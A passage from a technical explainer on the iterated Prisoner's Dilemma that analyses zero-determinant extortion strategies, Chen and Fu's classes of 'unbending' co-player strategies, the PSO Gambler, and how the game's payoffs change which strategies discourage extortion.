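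Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, traced the tie at P to the fact that neither strategy cooperates after mutual defection. Young worked this out for alternating moves and noted that it also holds for simultaneous moves. Once both players defect, they defect forever. An extortioner playing tit-for-tat always reaches this state, because the extortioner sometimes defects after mutual cooperation and tit-for-tat then defects in return. Starting from mutual cooperation, the χ = 3 extortioner described above takes about nine rounds on average to reach permanent mutual defection.

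Chen and Fu's definition of an unbending strategy requires X's payoff to keep falling as χ rises. Against tit-for-tat, the payoff is the same for every χ above 1, so they treat tit-for-tat as a limiting case. An extortioner who lowers χ from 3 to 1.5 therefore gains nothing against tit-for-tat, but gains 0.30 points a round against the generous player with κ = 2.

### Co-players against whom greed pays

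A co-player who cooperates at a constant rate doesn't reward X for cooperating, so X earns more by cooperating less. Against the coin-tosser, X must cooperate in half of all rounds to get an equal split (χ = 1), and in fewer rounds as χ increases. X's payoff therefore rises with χ, from 2.25 at χ = 1 towards a limit of 2.79.

In *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, an earlier version of their 2023 paper, Chen and Fu (2022) proved that if T + S > 2P, as in the conventional game, an extortioner's payoff rises with χ against any co-player who cooperates at a constant rate above zero.

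The crossing-lines picture also covers a player who ignores the other's moves. Such a player forces a line too, but Hilbe and colleagues point out that it always slopes downward. Against the coin-tosser, the possible payoffs run from (1.5, 4), when X always cooperates, to (3, 0.5), when X always defects. As χ rises, X's line crosses this one closer to (3, 0.5), so X gains while Y loses. Against the generous player, whose line slopes upward, X's and Y's payoffs can only rise or fall together.

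The total surplus still shrinks against the coin-tosser, from 2.5 at χ = 1 to 1.79 in the limit, but it falls by less than a third while X's share of it doubles.

### When the best demand is in between

X's payoff can also rise and then fall as its demand grows. Chen and Fu's example is a co-player Y that plays (0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.1). This odd strategy cooperates 95% of the time after X has exploited it, 10% of the time after mutual defection, and only 5% of the time after X has cooperated. The table compares it with the other co-players at conventional payoffs. In the last row φ is 0.01, and in the other rows φ makes no difference.

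| Y's fixed strategy | χ = 1 | χ = 2 | χ = 4 | χ = 10 | χ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous ZD player, κ = 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.14 | 2.05 | 2.03 |
| Tit-for-tat, both open by cooperating | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate or defect by coin toss | 2.25 | 2.47 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 2.75 |
| (0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.1) | 2.05 | 2.27 | 2.37 | 2.26 | 2.05 |

In the last row, X does best at a χ of about 4.3, which is far from both an equal split and the largest demand available.

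Raising χ has two opposing effects on X's score. X cooperates less, which raises its score because Y hardly ever rewards cooperation. But with φ fixed, X also switches more often between cooperating and defecting, because X's probabilities contain the product of χ and φ. Switching lowers X's score against this Y. While X is exploiting it, Y keeps cooperating 95% of the time. If X cooperates once and then defects again, Y is almost certainly defecting by then, and the two players are stuck in mutual defection for an average of ten rounds. When χ is high, the loss from switching outweighs the gain from cooperating less.

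The rise and fall in X's payoff as χ grows depends on holding φ fixed, which X doesn't have to do. A smaller φ makes X switch less often without changing the ratio it enforces, so X can have long runs of exploitation and still make a large demand. With φ close to zero, X's payoff against this Y rises steadily from 2.22 at χ = 1 towards 3.15.

φ matters here because Y is not a ZD player. X's line cuts through the polygon of payoffs available against Y along a whole segment, and φ determines where on that segment the players end up. Chen and Fu showed that an extortioner's payoff either rises steadily with φ, falls steadily or doesn't change, so X's best φ is always at one end of its range. A co-player who could hold X to a fair split at one value of φ might fail to do so at another. This is why their definition of an unbending strategy requires X's payoff to be independent of φ, as well as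 to fall with χ.

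## Which fixed strategies make a fair split the extortioner's best choice?

An extortioner's payoff against a generous ZD player falls as χ increases. Some other fixed strategies have the same effect without enforcing a linear payoff relation of their own. Chen and Fu searched for these among the memory-one strategies and called a strategy "unbending" if it meets two conditions.

### The definition

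Y's strategy is unbending if, against every extortioner with χ > 1,

- X's payoff does not depend on φ, and
- X's payoff falls as χ rises.

*Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* requires both players' payoffs to be independent of φ. This is no stronger than requiring it of X's payoff alone, because the linear relation X enforces determines Y's payoff from X's.

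The condition on χ discourages extortion. The condition on φ prevents X from escaping the loss by adjusting φ, which X could do against (0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.1).

This condition is a choice, and a strategy can fail it and still discourage extortion. Suppose Y plays (1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) at conventional payoffs. At χ = 2, X earns anything from 1.89 to 2.11 depending on φ, so Y is not unbending. The best φ for X is close to zero at every χ, and with that φ its payoff is

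s_X = 5/3 + (4/3)(χ + 4)/(13χ − 8).

X's payoff is 3 at χ = 1, 2.11 at χ = 2 and 1.77 in the limit of large χ, so X does best by asking for an equal split, even though it can adjust φ freely. The unbending strategies are therefore only some of those that make a fair split the extortioner's best choice, but they are the ones for which the algebra gives a complete list.

### Six solutions and four classes

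The list comes from the supplement to the 2022 version of Chen and Fu's paper. For a given q and χ, X's payoff is a ratio of two linear functions of φ, so if it has the same value at two different φ, it is constant. Chen and Fu set X's payoff at the largest allowed φ equal to its payoff at half that value, and solved for q. They found six solutions:

| Y's strategy satisfies | X's payoff as χ rises, if T + S > 2P | Class |
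|---|---|---|
| q1 = q2 = 1 | Always rises | None |
| q4 = 0 | Stays at P | None |
| q1 = 1 and q3 = 0 | Falls for some q2 and q4 | A |
| q2 = q3 = 0 | Always rises | B, empty in these games |
| q1 = q2 = q3 | Falls for some q1 and q4 | C |
| q4 is a certain linear function of q1, q2 and q3 | Falls for some q1, q2 and q3 | D |

The two solutions without a class never meet the condition on χ. If q1 = q2 = 1, once Y cooperates it does so forever, whatever X does, so X should demand as much as it can. If q4 = 0, play ends in permanent mutual defection, as it does against tit-for-tat, and X earns P at every χ above 1.

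For the other four, Chen and Fu checked the sign of the derivative. X's surplus over P always has the form

s_X − P = χ(a1·χ + a0) / (d2·χ² + d1·χ + d0),

where the a's and d's depend on q and on the game's payoffs. Its derivative with respect to χ has the same sign as

e2·χ² + e1·χ + e0, with e2 = a1·d1 − a0·d2, e1 = 2·a1·d0 and e0 = a0·d0.

Y is unbending if this expression is negative for every χ > 1. In classes B, C and D, a1 and d2 are zero, so only a0·d0 remains. X's payoff then either always rises or always falls as χ increases, and one inequality determines which. In class B, a0·d0 has the sign of T + S − 2P, so class B strategies exist only in games where taking turns exploiting each other gives a lower average payoff than mutual defection. In class A, all three terms can matter, and X's payoff can fall and then rise again as χ increases.

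### Class A: cooperation that is slow to return

A class A player always cooperates after mutual cooperation (q1 = 1) and never cooperates right after exploiting X (q3 = 0). It stops cooperating only when X exploits it, with probability 1 − q2, and starts again only after mutual defection, with probability q4.

Counting how often play enters and leaves each outcome shows why φ has no effect. Play can enter CC only from DC, because Y never cooperates after CD and X never cooperates after DD. At conventional payoffs, X cooperates after DC with probability φ(χ + 4) and Y does so with probability q2. Play leaves CC when X defects, which has probability 2φ(χ − 1). In the long run play enters CC as often as it leaves, so the number of CC rounds for each DC round is the ratio of these probabilities, and φ cancels. The same kind of count works for the other outcomes. For each round in which X exploits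 Y, the game has on average

- q2(χ + 4)/[2(χ − 1)] rounds of CC,
- (1 − q2)(χ + 4)/(4χ + 1) rounds of CD, and
- (1 − q2)/q4 rounds of DD.

The number of DD rounds doesn't depend on χ. It is the price Y charges for each exploitation, and X cannot bargain it down.

The numbers of CC and CD rounds both shrink as χ rises. X earns 3 in a CC round, so losing those lowers its average, but it earns 0 in a CD round, so losing those raises it. Y is unbending if the loss always outweighs the gain. Chen and Fu showed that X's payoff falls at every χ above 1 as long as it is still falling when χ is very large, so it is enough to compare the two effects there. If m is X's average payoff in that limit, the comparison comes to

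8·q2·(3 − m) ≥ 3·(1 − q2)·m.

When q4 is close to zero, almost every round is mutual defection and m is close to 1. The inequality then gives q2 > 3/19, or about 0.16. A larger q4 raises m, which makes the inequality harder to satisfy, so q4 has an upper limit. Chen and Fu give the full region for conventional payoffs as

3/19 < q2 < 1 and 0 < q4 ≤ 2(1 − q2)(19·q2 − 3)/(3·q2² − q2 + 30).

The upper limit on q4 reaches its maximum of 0.22 when q2 is about 0.57. A class A player therefore cooperates after mutual defection less than a quarter of the time.

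The region has the same shape in other games with T + S > 2P, where the lower limit on q2 is

(T + S − 2P)(P − S)/[(T − P)(T − S) − (P − S)²].

In the donation game, it is 0.2 when the benefit b is twice the cost c and 0.06 when b is 16 times c. The upper limit on q4 rises with b/c and approaches q2. When b/c is very high, almost any strategy (1, q2, 0, q4) is unbending if Y is at least as likely to forgive an exploitation as to end a run of mutual defection.

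### The PSO Gambler

The PSO Gambler is a class A strategy that existed before the class was defined. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained this memory-one strategy for tournament play by particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of candidate solutions through the search space and draws them towards the best ones found so far. The PSO Gambler plays (1, 0.522, 0, 0.121). It did well in their tournaments, though not as well as strategies with longer memories.

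The PSO Gambler's q2 is 0.522, which is above 3/19. At that q2, the upper limit on q4 is 0.218. The Gambler's q4 is 0.121, well below the limit, so it is unbending.

Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, give exact formulas for its payoffs against extortioners. The table compares these payoffs with what the same extortioner would earn against a player who always cooperates.

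| χ | X earns from the PSO Gambler | The PSO Gambler earns | X earns from always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 3.31 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 1.30 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.08 | 4.13 |
| No limit | 1.82 | 1 | 4.33 |

Raising χ from 1 to 1.5 lowers X's payoff by 0.86 points a round, and raising χ from 1.5 without limit lowers the payoff by only another 0.32. An X that already demands a lot therefore gains little from demanding slightly less, and has to come close to an equal split to recover most of the loss.

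Each time X exploits the PSO Gambler, an average of (1 − 0.522)/0.121, or about four, rounds of mutual defection follow. X gets 5 in one round and 1 in each of the other four, an average of 1.8, well below the 3 it could get from steady cooperation. At χ = 2, the players spend 58% of rounds in mutual defection and 23% in mutual cooperation, and X exploits the PSO Gambler in 15%.

As χ approaches 1, X's payoff approaches 3 smoothly, whereas against tit-for-tat it dropped from 3 to 1 as soon as χ exceeded 1. This is because the PSO Gambler sometimes cooperates after mutual defection, so the two players can always return to cooperation. An X that rarely defects after mutual cooperation therefore still spends most of the game cooperating.

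### Strategies just outside class A

Win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), has the form of class A, but its q2 is 0. Chen and Fu name it as an example of an unbending strategy, but it is one only in games with T + S < 2P. At conventional payoffs, an extortioner earns 1 + 5χ/(3χ + 2) against it, which rises from 2 towards 2.67 as χ grows. Win-stay lose-shift always defects after being exploited and always cooperates after mutual defection, so it never returns to mutual cooperation with an extortioner, who therefore loses no mutual cooperation by demanding more.

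Other strategies fail the condition on χ but still make a fair split X's best choice. If Y plays (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), its q4 is well above the limit of 0.21 for that q2. X's payoff falls from 3 to 2.74 as χ rises to about 2.3, then climbs back towards 2.84. It never returns to 3, so X still does best with χ close to 1. The counts of rounds show how far this extends. For strategies of the form (1, q2, 0, q4) with q2 above 0, no extortioner can earn more than 3 as long as

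q4 ≤ 8(1 − q2)/(5 + 3·q2).

At q2 = 0.5, this allows any q4 up to 0.62, about three times the limit for an unbending strategy. But with q4 = 1, a demanding extortioner earns up to 3.33, because each exploitation leads to only half a round of mutual defection on average.

The stricter limit matters if X adjusts χ in small steps. Against (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), an X that started with a χ of 5 would raise its payoff a little by increasing χ, and so would gradually move away from the fair split. Every small reduction in χ raises X's payoff against an unbending player.

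### Class C: one exception to a constant rate

A class C player cooperates with probability q4 after mutual defection and with probability q1 after every other outcome. It differs from the constant cooperators, against whom extortion pays, only in its response to mutual defection.

φ has no effect here because an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. So whenever X cooperates, the previous outcome was not DD, and Y cooperates in the same round with probability q1. This fixes the ratio of CC to CD rounds at q1 to 1 − q1. X's line and Y's rate of switching then determine the rest.

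When T + S > 2P, Chen and Fu's conditions for class C are

q1 > (P − S)/(R − S) and 0 < q4 < [(R − S)q1 − (P − S)](1 − q1)/[(T − S) − (R − S)q1],

with q1 below 1. At conventional payoffs, q1 must exceed 1/3, and q4 must be less than (3·q1 − 1)(1 − q1)/(5 − 3·q1). This limit is never higher than about 0.11. Y has to be so slow to leave mutual defection that X loses more by causing it than it gains from exploiting Y's indifference to the other outcomes.

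For example, an extortioner earns 2.62 against (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.05) as χ tends to 1, 2.49 at χ = 2 and 2.38 in the limit of large χ. The incentive to be fair is weak, because even the largest demand lowers X's payoff by only 0.24 points a round, compared with 1.18 against the PSO Gambler.

Class C also depends on X never cooperating after mutual defection. Chen and Fu repeated their search for ZD players whose baseline is slightly above P, meaning an extortioner that sometimes cooperates after mutual defection, perhaps by mistake. φ then affects X's payoff unless Y cooperates at the same rate after all four outcomes, and among Y players who do, only those who almost never cooperate discourage larger demands. Classes A and D remain, with slightly different boundaries.

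### Class D: the ZD strategies with a baseline above P

In class D, q4 satisfies

(2R − T − S)q4 = (R − P)(q2 + q3 − 1) + (T + S − 2P)(1 − q1),

which at conventional payoffs is q4 = 1 − 3·q1 + 2(q2 + q3). Every ZD strategy satisfies this equation. Hilbe and colleagues had already noted that the ZD strategies form a three-dimensional subset of the four-dimensional cube of memory-one strategies, and this equation describes the subset.

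φ drops out here because, as with the generous player, it affects neither of the two lines that cross.

X's payoff falls with χ if two inequalities hold. One is q4 > 0, and the other is

(T − S)(1 − q1) + (T − R)q3 < (R − S)(1 − q2).

Substituting the general ZD formulas, with Y's own baseline O, factor κ and normalization factor, simplifies these conditions. In the second inequality, O and κ cancel, and the left side minus the right side equals −(T − S)(2R − T − S) times Y's normalization factor. The inequality therefore holds exactly when Y's normalization factor is positive, which excludes ZD players whose lines slope downward, such as the coin-tosser. Given a positive normalization factor, q4 > 0 exactly when (κ − 1)(O − P) is positive. Class D therefore consists of exactly the ZD strategies with a baseline above P and a factor above 1.

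For example, (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1) satisfies the equation, since 1 − 2.7 + 1.8 = 0.1, and the inequality, since 0.5 + 1.4 is less than 2.4. Its parameters follow from its probabilities. The normalization factor is (2.4 − 1.9)/5 = 0.1. The baseline is

O = P + (R − P)·q4/(1 − q1 + q4) = 1 + 2 × 0.1/0.2 = 2,

and κ = 2. This player enforces s_Y − 2 = 2(s_X − 2). Putting O = 2 in place of R in the crossing-lines formula gives X a payoff of (3χ − 1)/(2χ − 1), which is 2 as χ tends to 1, 1.67 at χ = 2 and 1.5 in the limit.

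Two kinds of ZD player lie at the boundaries of class D. When q4 = 0, Y is an extortioner, and X earns P whatever it demands. When the second inequality becomes an equality, Y is an equalizer, and X earns O whatever it demands. Between these boundaries, a larger demand always lowers X's payoff.

Chen and Fu found that if X is a ZD player with a baseline above P, raising χ lowers X's payoff only when Y's baseline is higher than X's, and increases it when X's baseline is higher. An extortioner's baseline is P, the lowest possible, so every ZD player in class D has a higher one.

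A memory-one strategy picked at random is almost never unbending, because classes A and C are only two-dimensional and even class D, the largest of the three, has zero volume in the four-dimensional cube. When Chen and Fu write of the "ubiquity" of unbending properties in common strategies, they are referring to a few well-known strategies, several of which set some probabilities to exactly 0 or 1.

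The zero volume comes from the condition on φ, which requires exact equalities. Strategies close to an unbending one can work almost as well. If Y plays (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.15) instead of (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1), its strategy is no longer in class D, and X's payoff depends on φ. But at χ = 2, X earns between 1.87 and 1.88 over the whole range of φ, and as χ tends to 1, it earns between 2.17 and 2.19. X still does best at an equal split.

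### What the fair split pays

Every unbending strategy pushes an extortioner towards equal payoffs, but the size of those payoffs varies. The table gives the general value for each case and an example at conventional payoffs.

| Class | Each player's payoff as χ tends to 1 | Example | X earns as χ tends to 1 | X earns at χ = 2 | X earns in the limit of large χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R | PSO Gambler | 3 | 1.99 | 1.82 |
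| D, with O = R | R | (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 3 | 2.33 | 2 |
| D, with O below R | O | (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 + (3 − q1)q4/[(1 − q1)² + (2 − q1)q4] | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.05) | 2.62 | 2.49 | 2.38 |

The fair split gives each player R only if q1 = 1. Both players can average R only if they cooperate together in almost every round, because every other outcome gives a smaller total. If Y sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, that cooperation keeps breaking down, and both players average less than R even when X makes no demand. Every class A strategy and the generous ZD strategies in class D have q1 = 1. No class C strategy does, so its fair split always gives each player less than R.

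In class D the baseline depends only on q1 and q4, which determine how often Y defects after mutual cooperation and how often it cooperates after mutual defection. If the two are equally likely, as in (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the baseline is halfway between P and R. If Y is ten times as likely to defect after mutual cooperation as to cooperate after mutual defection, the baseline is only 1.18. An extortioner facing this player still does best with an equal split, but that split is barely better than mutual defection.

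A fair split with a class C strategy can give a payoff close to R, but only if the strategy returns to cooperation soon enough after mutual defection. Chen and Fu describe a strategy called "willing", (1, 1, 1, 0), which cooperates unless both players have just defected. It lies on the edge of class C, and nearby members have the form (1 − δ, 1 − δ, 1 − δ, ε), with δ and ε small. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, the fair split gives each player 2.95. With the same δ and ε = 0.0001, it gives only 2. Both strategies are almost identical to "willing", but the second takes 10,000 rounds on average to offer cooperation after mutual defection, so breakdowns take up half the game even though they are rare.

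Players who split the payoff fairly can therefore still defect often. Suppose X plays tit-for-tat, the extortioner's limit at χ = 1 with the largest φ, against (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1). In every seven rounds, on average, both players cooperate in two, both defect in three, and each exploits the other in one. Each player averages 2 points per round. X cannot do better with any larger χ, but both players earn one point less per round than they would by cooperating throughout.

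## How do the game's payoffs change the answer?

Most of the results so far assumed T + S > 2P. This means that two players who take turns exploiting each other, averaging (T + S)/2 each per round, do better than two who always defect and get P each. The inequality holds at the conventional payoffs, where 5 > 2, and in every donation game, where T + S − 2P equals b − c.

A Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have to satisfy T + S > 2P. Chen and Fu give a counterexample with R = 1, S = −3, T = 2 and P = 0, which I'll call the harsh game. These payoffs meet both conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma, but players who take turns exploiting each other average −0.5 a round, while mutual defection gives them 0. T + S − 2P equals (T − P) − (P − S), which is the exploiter's gain relative to mutual defection minus the victim's loss. At conventional payoffs the exploiter gains 4 and the victim loses 1, while in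 the harsh game the exploiter gains 2 and the victim loses 3.

### Room below mutual defection

The possible pairs of average payoffs fill the region spanned by the four outcomes (R, R), (T, S), (S, T) and (P, P). At conventional payoffs this region is a quadrilateral, and no outcome gives the two players less than 2P in total. In the harsh game, (P, P) lies above the segment joining (T, S) and (S, T), so the region is a triangle with (P, P) inside it, and both players can average less than P.

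An extortioner's line passes through (P, P), and in the harsh game it continues below that point. X's surplus there is still χ times Y's, but both are negative, so X scores lower than Y. At χ = 2, the line runs from (−0.67, −0.33) up to (1.11, 0.56), the payoffs when Y always cooperates.

This can't happen if T + S ≥ 2P. The two players' surpluses over P add up to (1 + χ)(s_Y − P), and this sum can't be negative because every outcome gives the pair at least 2P. Y therefore earns at least P, and X earns at least as much as Y. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, use the strict form of this condition when they class extortioners as "competitive", meaning they never earn less than their co-player.

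Whatever the game's payoffs, an extortioner earns less than its opponent Y only when both earn less than P. Y could get P from any extortioner by always defecting, so a Y that beats an extortioner earns less than it could have.

### The limit on φ

The sign of T + S − 2P also determines how large φ can be. Two of the extortioner's probabilities set limits:

- p2 cannot fall below 0, so φ ≤ 1/[χ(T − P) + (P − S)];
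- p3 cannot exceed 1, so φ ≤ 1/[(T − P) + χ(P − S)].

The first denominator minus the second is (χ − 1)(T + S − 2P), so the first limit is stricter if T + S > 2P, and the second is stricter if T + S < 2P.

Press and Dyson's upper limit on φ keeps p2 from falling below 0 but doesn't always keep p3 from rising above 1. In the harsh game at χ = 3, their formula would allow φ = 1/9, which makes p3 equal to 11/9. The correct limit is 1/11, and the extortioner with that φ plays (9/11, 2/11, 1, 0), so it always cooperates after exploiting Y. At conventional payoffs, the extortioner with χ = 3 and the largest φ plays (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), so it always defects after Y exploits it.

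### Which strategies never fall behind

Adding the formulas for p2 and p3 gives

p2 + p3 = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(T + S − 2P).

The sum p2 + p3 is below 1 at conventional payoffs and above 1 in the harsh game. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang and Lin, 2017) proves that, apart from a few strategies whose results depend on the opening moves, a memory-one player is guaranteed to earn at least as much as its co-player if and only if p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 ≤ 1.

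The first condition is necessary because always defecting beats anyone who cooperates after mutual defection. The second follows from counting X's switches between cooperation and defection. If p4 = 0, X resumes cooperating only after it has exploited Y, so in the long run

p3·v3 = (1 − p1)·v1 + (1 − p2)·v2.

If p3 is at most 1 − p2, this equation implies that v3 is at least v2. X then exploits Y at least as often as Y exploits X, so X earns at least as much as Y.

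If p2 + p3 is above 1, the co-player (0, 0, 0, 1) beats X. It cooperates only after mutual defection, so play repeats a cycle. Both players defect, then Y cooperates and X exploits it, and then Y defects until the next mutual defection. X cooperates with probability p3 in the round after it exploits Y and continues with probability p2, so Y exploits X in an average of

ρ = p3/(1 − p2) = [(T − P) + χ(P − S)] / [χ(T − P) + (P − S)]

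rounds per cycle. X exploits Y in exactly one. X therefore falls behind whenever ρ exceeds 1, which happens at every χ > 1 if T + S < 2P.

Wang and Lin concluded that all extortioners are "invincible". Their proof treats T + S > 2P as part of the game's definition, although they omit it from their list of the game's conditions. The conclusion is correct for the conventional game but not for every Prisoner's Dilemma.

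The value of ρ also determines whether a co-player who always defects has any reason to start cooperating with an extortioner. If Y cooperates once after mutual defection, it loses P − S in that round and then gains T − P in each of ρ rounds on average. The net gain is

(T − S)(T + S − 2P) / [χ(T − P) + (P − S)].

Against an extortioner with χ = 3, the slope of Y's payoff at full defection is 1.15 at conventional payoffs and −0.56 in the harsh game. Press and Dyson derived this slope and noted that it can turn negative as P approaches R. With R = 3, S = 0 and T = 5, it is negative when P exceeds 2.5. When the slope is negative, a Y that starts from full defection and improves its payoff in small steps stays there, so X gets only P. Always cooperating is still Y's best response in the harsh game, where it earns Y 0.38 against χ = 3, but Y can't reach it by small improvements from full defection.

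### Win-stay lose-shift in both games

Win-stay lose-shift and an extortioner never return to mutual cooperation once it breaks down, so in the long run they repeat the cycle just described.

| χ | Conventional: X earns | Conventional: Y earns | Harsh game: X earns | Harsh game: Y earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.63 | −0.45 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 1.45 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
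| 10 | 2.56 | 1.16 | −0.64 | −0.06 |
| No limit | 2.67 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 |

At conventional payoffs, ρ falls from 1 towards 1/4 as χ rises. X's payoff rises because Y exploits X less often, but however large χ is, X gets less than the 3 points a round it would get from steady cooperation.

In the harsh game, ρ rises from 1 towards 3/2. X earns −5χ/(7χ + 8) and Y earns −5/(7χ + 8). As χ grows, X's payoff falls and Y's rises towards 0. Win-stay lose-shift is unbending here, and it beats every extortioner.

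But the fair split it encourages is poor. As χ tends to 1, each player gets −1/3, which is worse than mutual defection, while steady cooperation would give each 1. If X may use any strategy, it can also get 1 by always defecting, which ties with steady cooperation as it does at conventional payoffs.

X's payoff jumps at exactly χ = 1, where X always cooperates after mutual cooperation, so two players who open by cooperating earn 1 every round. If χ is just above 1, X eventually defects and cooperation never resumes. With χ = 1.01 and φ = 0.1, X defects after mutual cooperation only once in 1,000 rounds on average. The long-run averages in the table leave out that first stretch of cooperation, which could make up most of a real game.

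### Class B

Win-stay lose-shift belongs to class B, the strategies with q2 = q3 = 0, which never cooperate after a round in which the two moves differed. After mutual defection, a class B player cooperates with probability q4, so each cycle contains an average of 1/q4 rounds of mutual defection. A cycle against win-stay lose-shift contains only one such round, but a cycle against another class B player can contain many.

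X's total surplus over one cycle is χ(T − S)(T + S − 2P)/[χ(T − P) + (P − S)], which is negative if T + S < 2P. In that case, Chen and Fu showed that every class B strategy with q4 > 0 is unbending, regardless of its q1.

A lower q4 spreads the same loss over more rounds. In the harsh game, each player's payoff as χ tends to 1 is −q4/(2·q4 + 1), which is −0.33 at q4 = 1 and −0.08 at q4 = 0.1. This payoff approaches 0 as Y gets closer to always defecting, so no class B player gives an extortioner with χ > 1 as much as P. Chen and Fu state that the two players can earn up to R in class B, but this is true only when χ is exactly 1, q1 = 1 and both players open by cooperating.

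### Larger classes A and C

Against a class A player, (1, q2, 0, q4), if X demands more at conventional payoffs, the players cooperate with each other less often, but Y also exploits X in fewer rounds. If T + S < 2P, demanding more still reduces mutual cooperation, and Y exploits X in more rounds.

When q2 is above 0, the strategy is then unbending as long as a single exploitation, together with what follows it, doesn't pay X more than steady cooperation. In the harsh game, exploiting Y once gains X one point over R. For an X with χ close to 1, an average of 1 − q2 rounds follow in which Y exploits X, costing 4 points each, and (1 − q2)/q4 rounds of mutual defection, costing 1 point each. The condition is therefore

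4(1 − q2) + (1 − q2)/q4 ≥ 1.

Any q4 above 0 satisfies this condition if q2 is at most 0.8. Class A covers about 85% of the possible pairs of q2 and q4 in the harsh game, compared with about 12% at conventional payoffs.

Class A players with q2 above 0 can return to mutual cooperation, so they avoid the main weakness of win-stay lose-shift. For example, (1, 0.2, 0, 0.5) gives X the following payoffs in the harsh game:

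| χ | X earns | Y earns |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.14 | −0.01 |

The fair split is worth R here, and an X that demands more than χ = 3.5 finishes behind Y.

Class C strategies have the form (q1, q1, q1, q4). The kind found at conventional payoffs, with a high q1 and a very low q4, also exists when T + S < 2P. Chen and Fu found a second kind, with any q4 above 0 and

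q1 < (2P − T − S)/(R + P − T − S),

which is 1/2 in the harsh game.

This second kind includes players who ignore X. Suppose Y cooperates a quarter of the time whatever happens. An extortioner's payoff in the harsh game is −0.25χ/(χ + 1), which falls from −0.125 towards −0.25 as χ grows. At conventional payoffs, extortion always benefits X against a player like this.

In the harsh game, the payoffs available against this Y always add up to −0.25, so the line X enforces can meet them only where both payoffs are negative. Raising χ gives X a larger share of the loss and requires X to cooperate more, from 25% of rounds as χ tends to 1 to 30% as χ grows without bound. X would earn 0.5 by always defecting. An unbending strategy in such a game may therefore make an equal split the extortioner's best choice without rewarding cooperation.

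Class D still consists of the ZD strategies with a baseline above P and a factor above 1. When an extortioner X plays a generous ZD player, their payoffs depend on R, P and their factors, but not on T or S. If κ = 2 in the harsh game, an extortioner with χ = 2 earns 0.67 and the generous player earns 0.33. As before, X earns less by demanding more, but still earns more than the generous player.

### When the extortioner ends behind

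Chen and Fu list four cases in which an unbending player outscores an extortioner, all of which require T + S < 2P. One of them, class A with q2 = 0, is part of class B, which leaves three:

| Y's strategy | X ends behind | In the harsh game |
|---|---|---|
| Class B | At every χ > 1 | Any q1, any q4 above 0 |
| Class A with 0 < q2 < (2P − T − S)/(P − S) | When χ is large enough | q2 < 1/3 and χ > (1 + 2·q2)/(1 − 3·q2) |
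| Class C with q1 < (2P − T − S)/(R + P − T − S) | At every χ > 1 | q1 < 1/2, any q4 above 0 |

One sentence in the methods section of Chen and Fu's journal article has the inequality backwards, as 2P < T + S. The rest of the article has T + S < 2P, as does *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*.

The table covers only unbending co-players, but others can also earn more than an extortioner. In the harsh game, Y's strategy (0.4, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2) belongs to none of the four classes, yet an extortioner with χ = 2 and the largest possible φ earns −0.31 against it, while Y earns −0.15.

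Chen and Fu also matched ZD players with χ = 2 against co-players drawn at random from all memory-one strategies. The extortioner always came out ahead at conventional payoffs but sometimes fell behind in the harsh game. In both games, raising the ZD player's baseline O above P made it less likely to finish ahead, since it does so only if its co-player averages more than O. Its chance of finishing ahead fell slowly at first at conventional payoffs and quickly in the harsh game. Larger values of χ helped a ZD player with a low baseline stay ahead at conventional payoffs, but made it more likely to fall behind in the harsh game.

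## Is the fair split still best when the player may use any strategy?

Against an unbending co-player, an extortioner does best by demanding an equal split. But X could instead defect in every round, cooperate in every round, or mix the two in some other way, and one of these strategies might earn more than the fair split.

The answer depends largely on q1, the probability that Y cooperates after mutual cooperation. If q1 = 1 and both players open by cooperating, X can earn R in every round by never defecting. The fair split is then X's best reply unless some pattern of defection averages more than R. If q1 is below 1, Y sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, so the players cannot both average R.

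### Two ways to profit from defecting

Akin solved the case q1 = 1. No strategy of any memory length earns X more than R, and X can earn R only by cooperating in almost every round, exactly when Y's strategy meets two conditions:

- the always-defect condition, q4(T − R) < (1 − q2)(R − P);
- the defect-once condition, q3(T − R) < (1 − q2)(R − S).

Each condition makes one particular deviation unprofitable. Suppose the players are cooperating and X begins to defect forever. Y keeps cooperating with probability q2 after each exploitation, so X exploits it for 1/(1 − q2) rounds on average and gains T − R in each. Both players then defect for 1/q4 rounds on average, and X loses R − P in each, until Y cooperates again and the cycle restarts. X does worse by defecting if (T − R)/(1 − q2) is less than (R − P)/q4, which is the always-defect condition.

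Alternatively, X can defect once and then cooperate until Y returns to cooperation. X gains T − R in the first round. With probability 1 − q2, Y then defects for an average of 1/q3 rounds, and X loses R − S in each. The deviation leaves X worse off if T − R is less than (1 − q2)(R − S)/q3, which is the defect-once condition. A memory-one X that repeats this deviation at every opportunity plays (0, 1, 1, 1).

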